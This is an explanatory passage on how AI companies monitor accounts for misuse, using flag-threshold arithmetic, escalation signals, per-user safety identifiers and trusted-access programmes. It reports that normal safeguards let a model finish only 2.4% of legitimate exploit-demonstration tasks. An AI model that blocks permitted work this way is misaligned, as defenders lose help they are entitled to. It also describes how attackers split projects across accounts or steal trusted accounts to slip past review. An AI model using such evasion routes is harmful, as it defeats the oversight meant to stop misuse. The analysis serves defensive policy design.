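The argument about repeated requests is strongest when a company reviews accounts after several flags, because an attacker can then no longer retry each step without risking a review. But harmless users accumulate flags too, and they vastly outnumber attackers.

Suppose a company reviews any account that receives three flags, and compare three kinds of user:

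- An attacker sends 50 harmful requests, and the classifier catches each with a probability of 20%. The chance of a review is 99.9%.
- An ordinary user sends 1,000 requests, of which the classifier wrongly flags 0.05%. The chance of a review is about 1.4%.
- A biologist sends 1,000 requests, of which it wrongly flags 1%. The chance of a review is 99.7%.

With 100 million ordinary users, the company would have to review about 1.4 million harmless accounts. If the review also included 100 attackers, about one reviewed account in 14,000 would belong to an attacker. That is much higher than one in a million, but still far too low to justify automatic bans.

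Raising the limit to ten flags would remove almost all ordinary users from review. It would also lower the attacker's chance of being reviewed to about 56%, compared with about 54% for the biologist, so the number of flags would barely distinguish the two. A reviewer would have to look at what they were asking for and how their requests fitted together.

OpenAI uses several signals for this purpose, including signs of malicious intent and requests that escalate towards harm. In biology, repeated attempts to get practical help that crosses the policy boundary can count against a user. OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" in subjects with so many legitimate uses.

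Many people also reach a model through another company's app, so thousands of users may appear to OpenAI as a single customer. The app's developer can attach a safety identifier to each request, which lets OpenAI act against one user without cutting off the others. OpenAI expects some attackers to spread a project across several accounts, which makes reviews less effective.

A company that suspects an account but isn't sure can tighten the safeguards on it instead of banning it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of risky cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. The monitoring system also uses more context for these users, which should help it recognise a project made up of separate steps. Both measures suit the low precision of the flags. OpenAI hasn't published figures for how many attackers they catch or how many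 harmless users they affect.

OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme gives approved security professionals looser limits on GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's tests on tasks that involved writing a working demonstration of a software flaw, the model completed 2.4% under the normal safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Defenders need such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first, so the normal safeguards block a lot of legitimate work.

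OpenAI and Anthropic both have similar programmes for biology. These programmes make it easier to keep strict rules for everyone else, but the company has to check applicants carefully and make sure that only the approved person uses each account. OpenAI lists stolen trusted accounts among the threats to GPT-6 Astra, and individual members must turn on additional account security before using Daybreak Blue.
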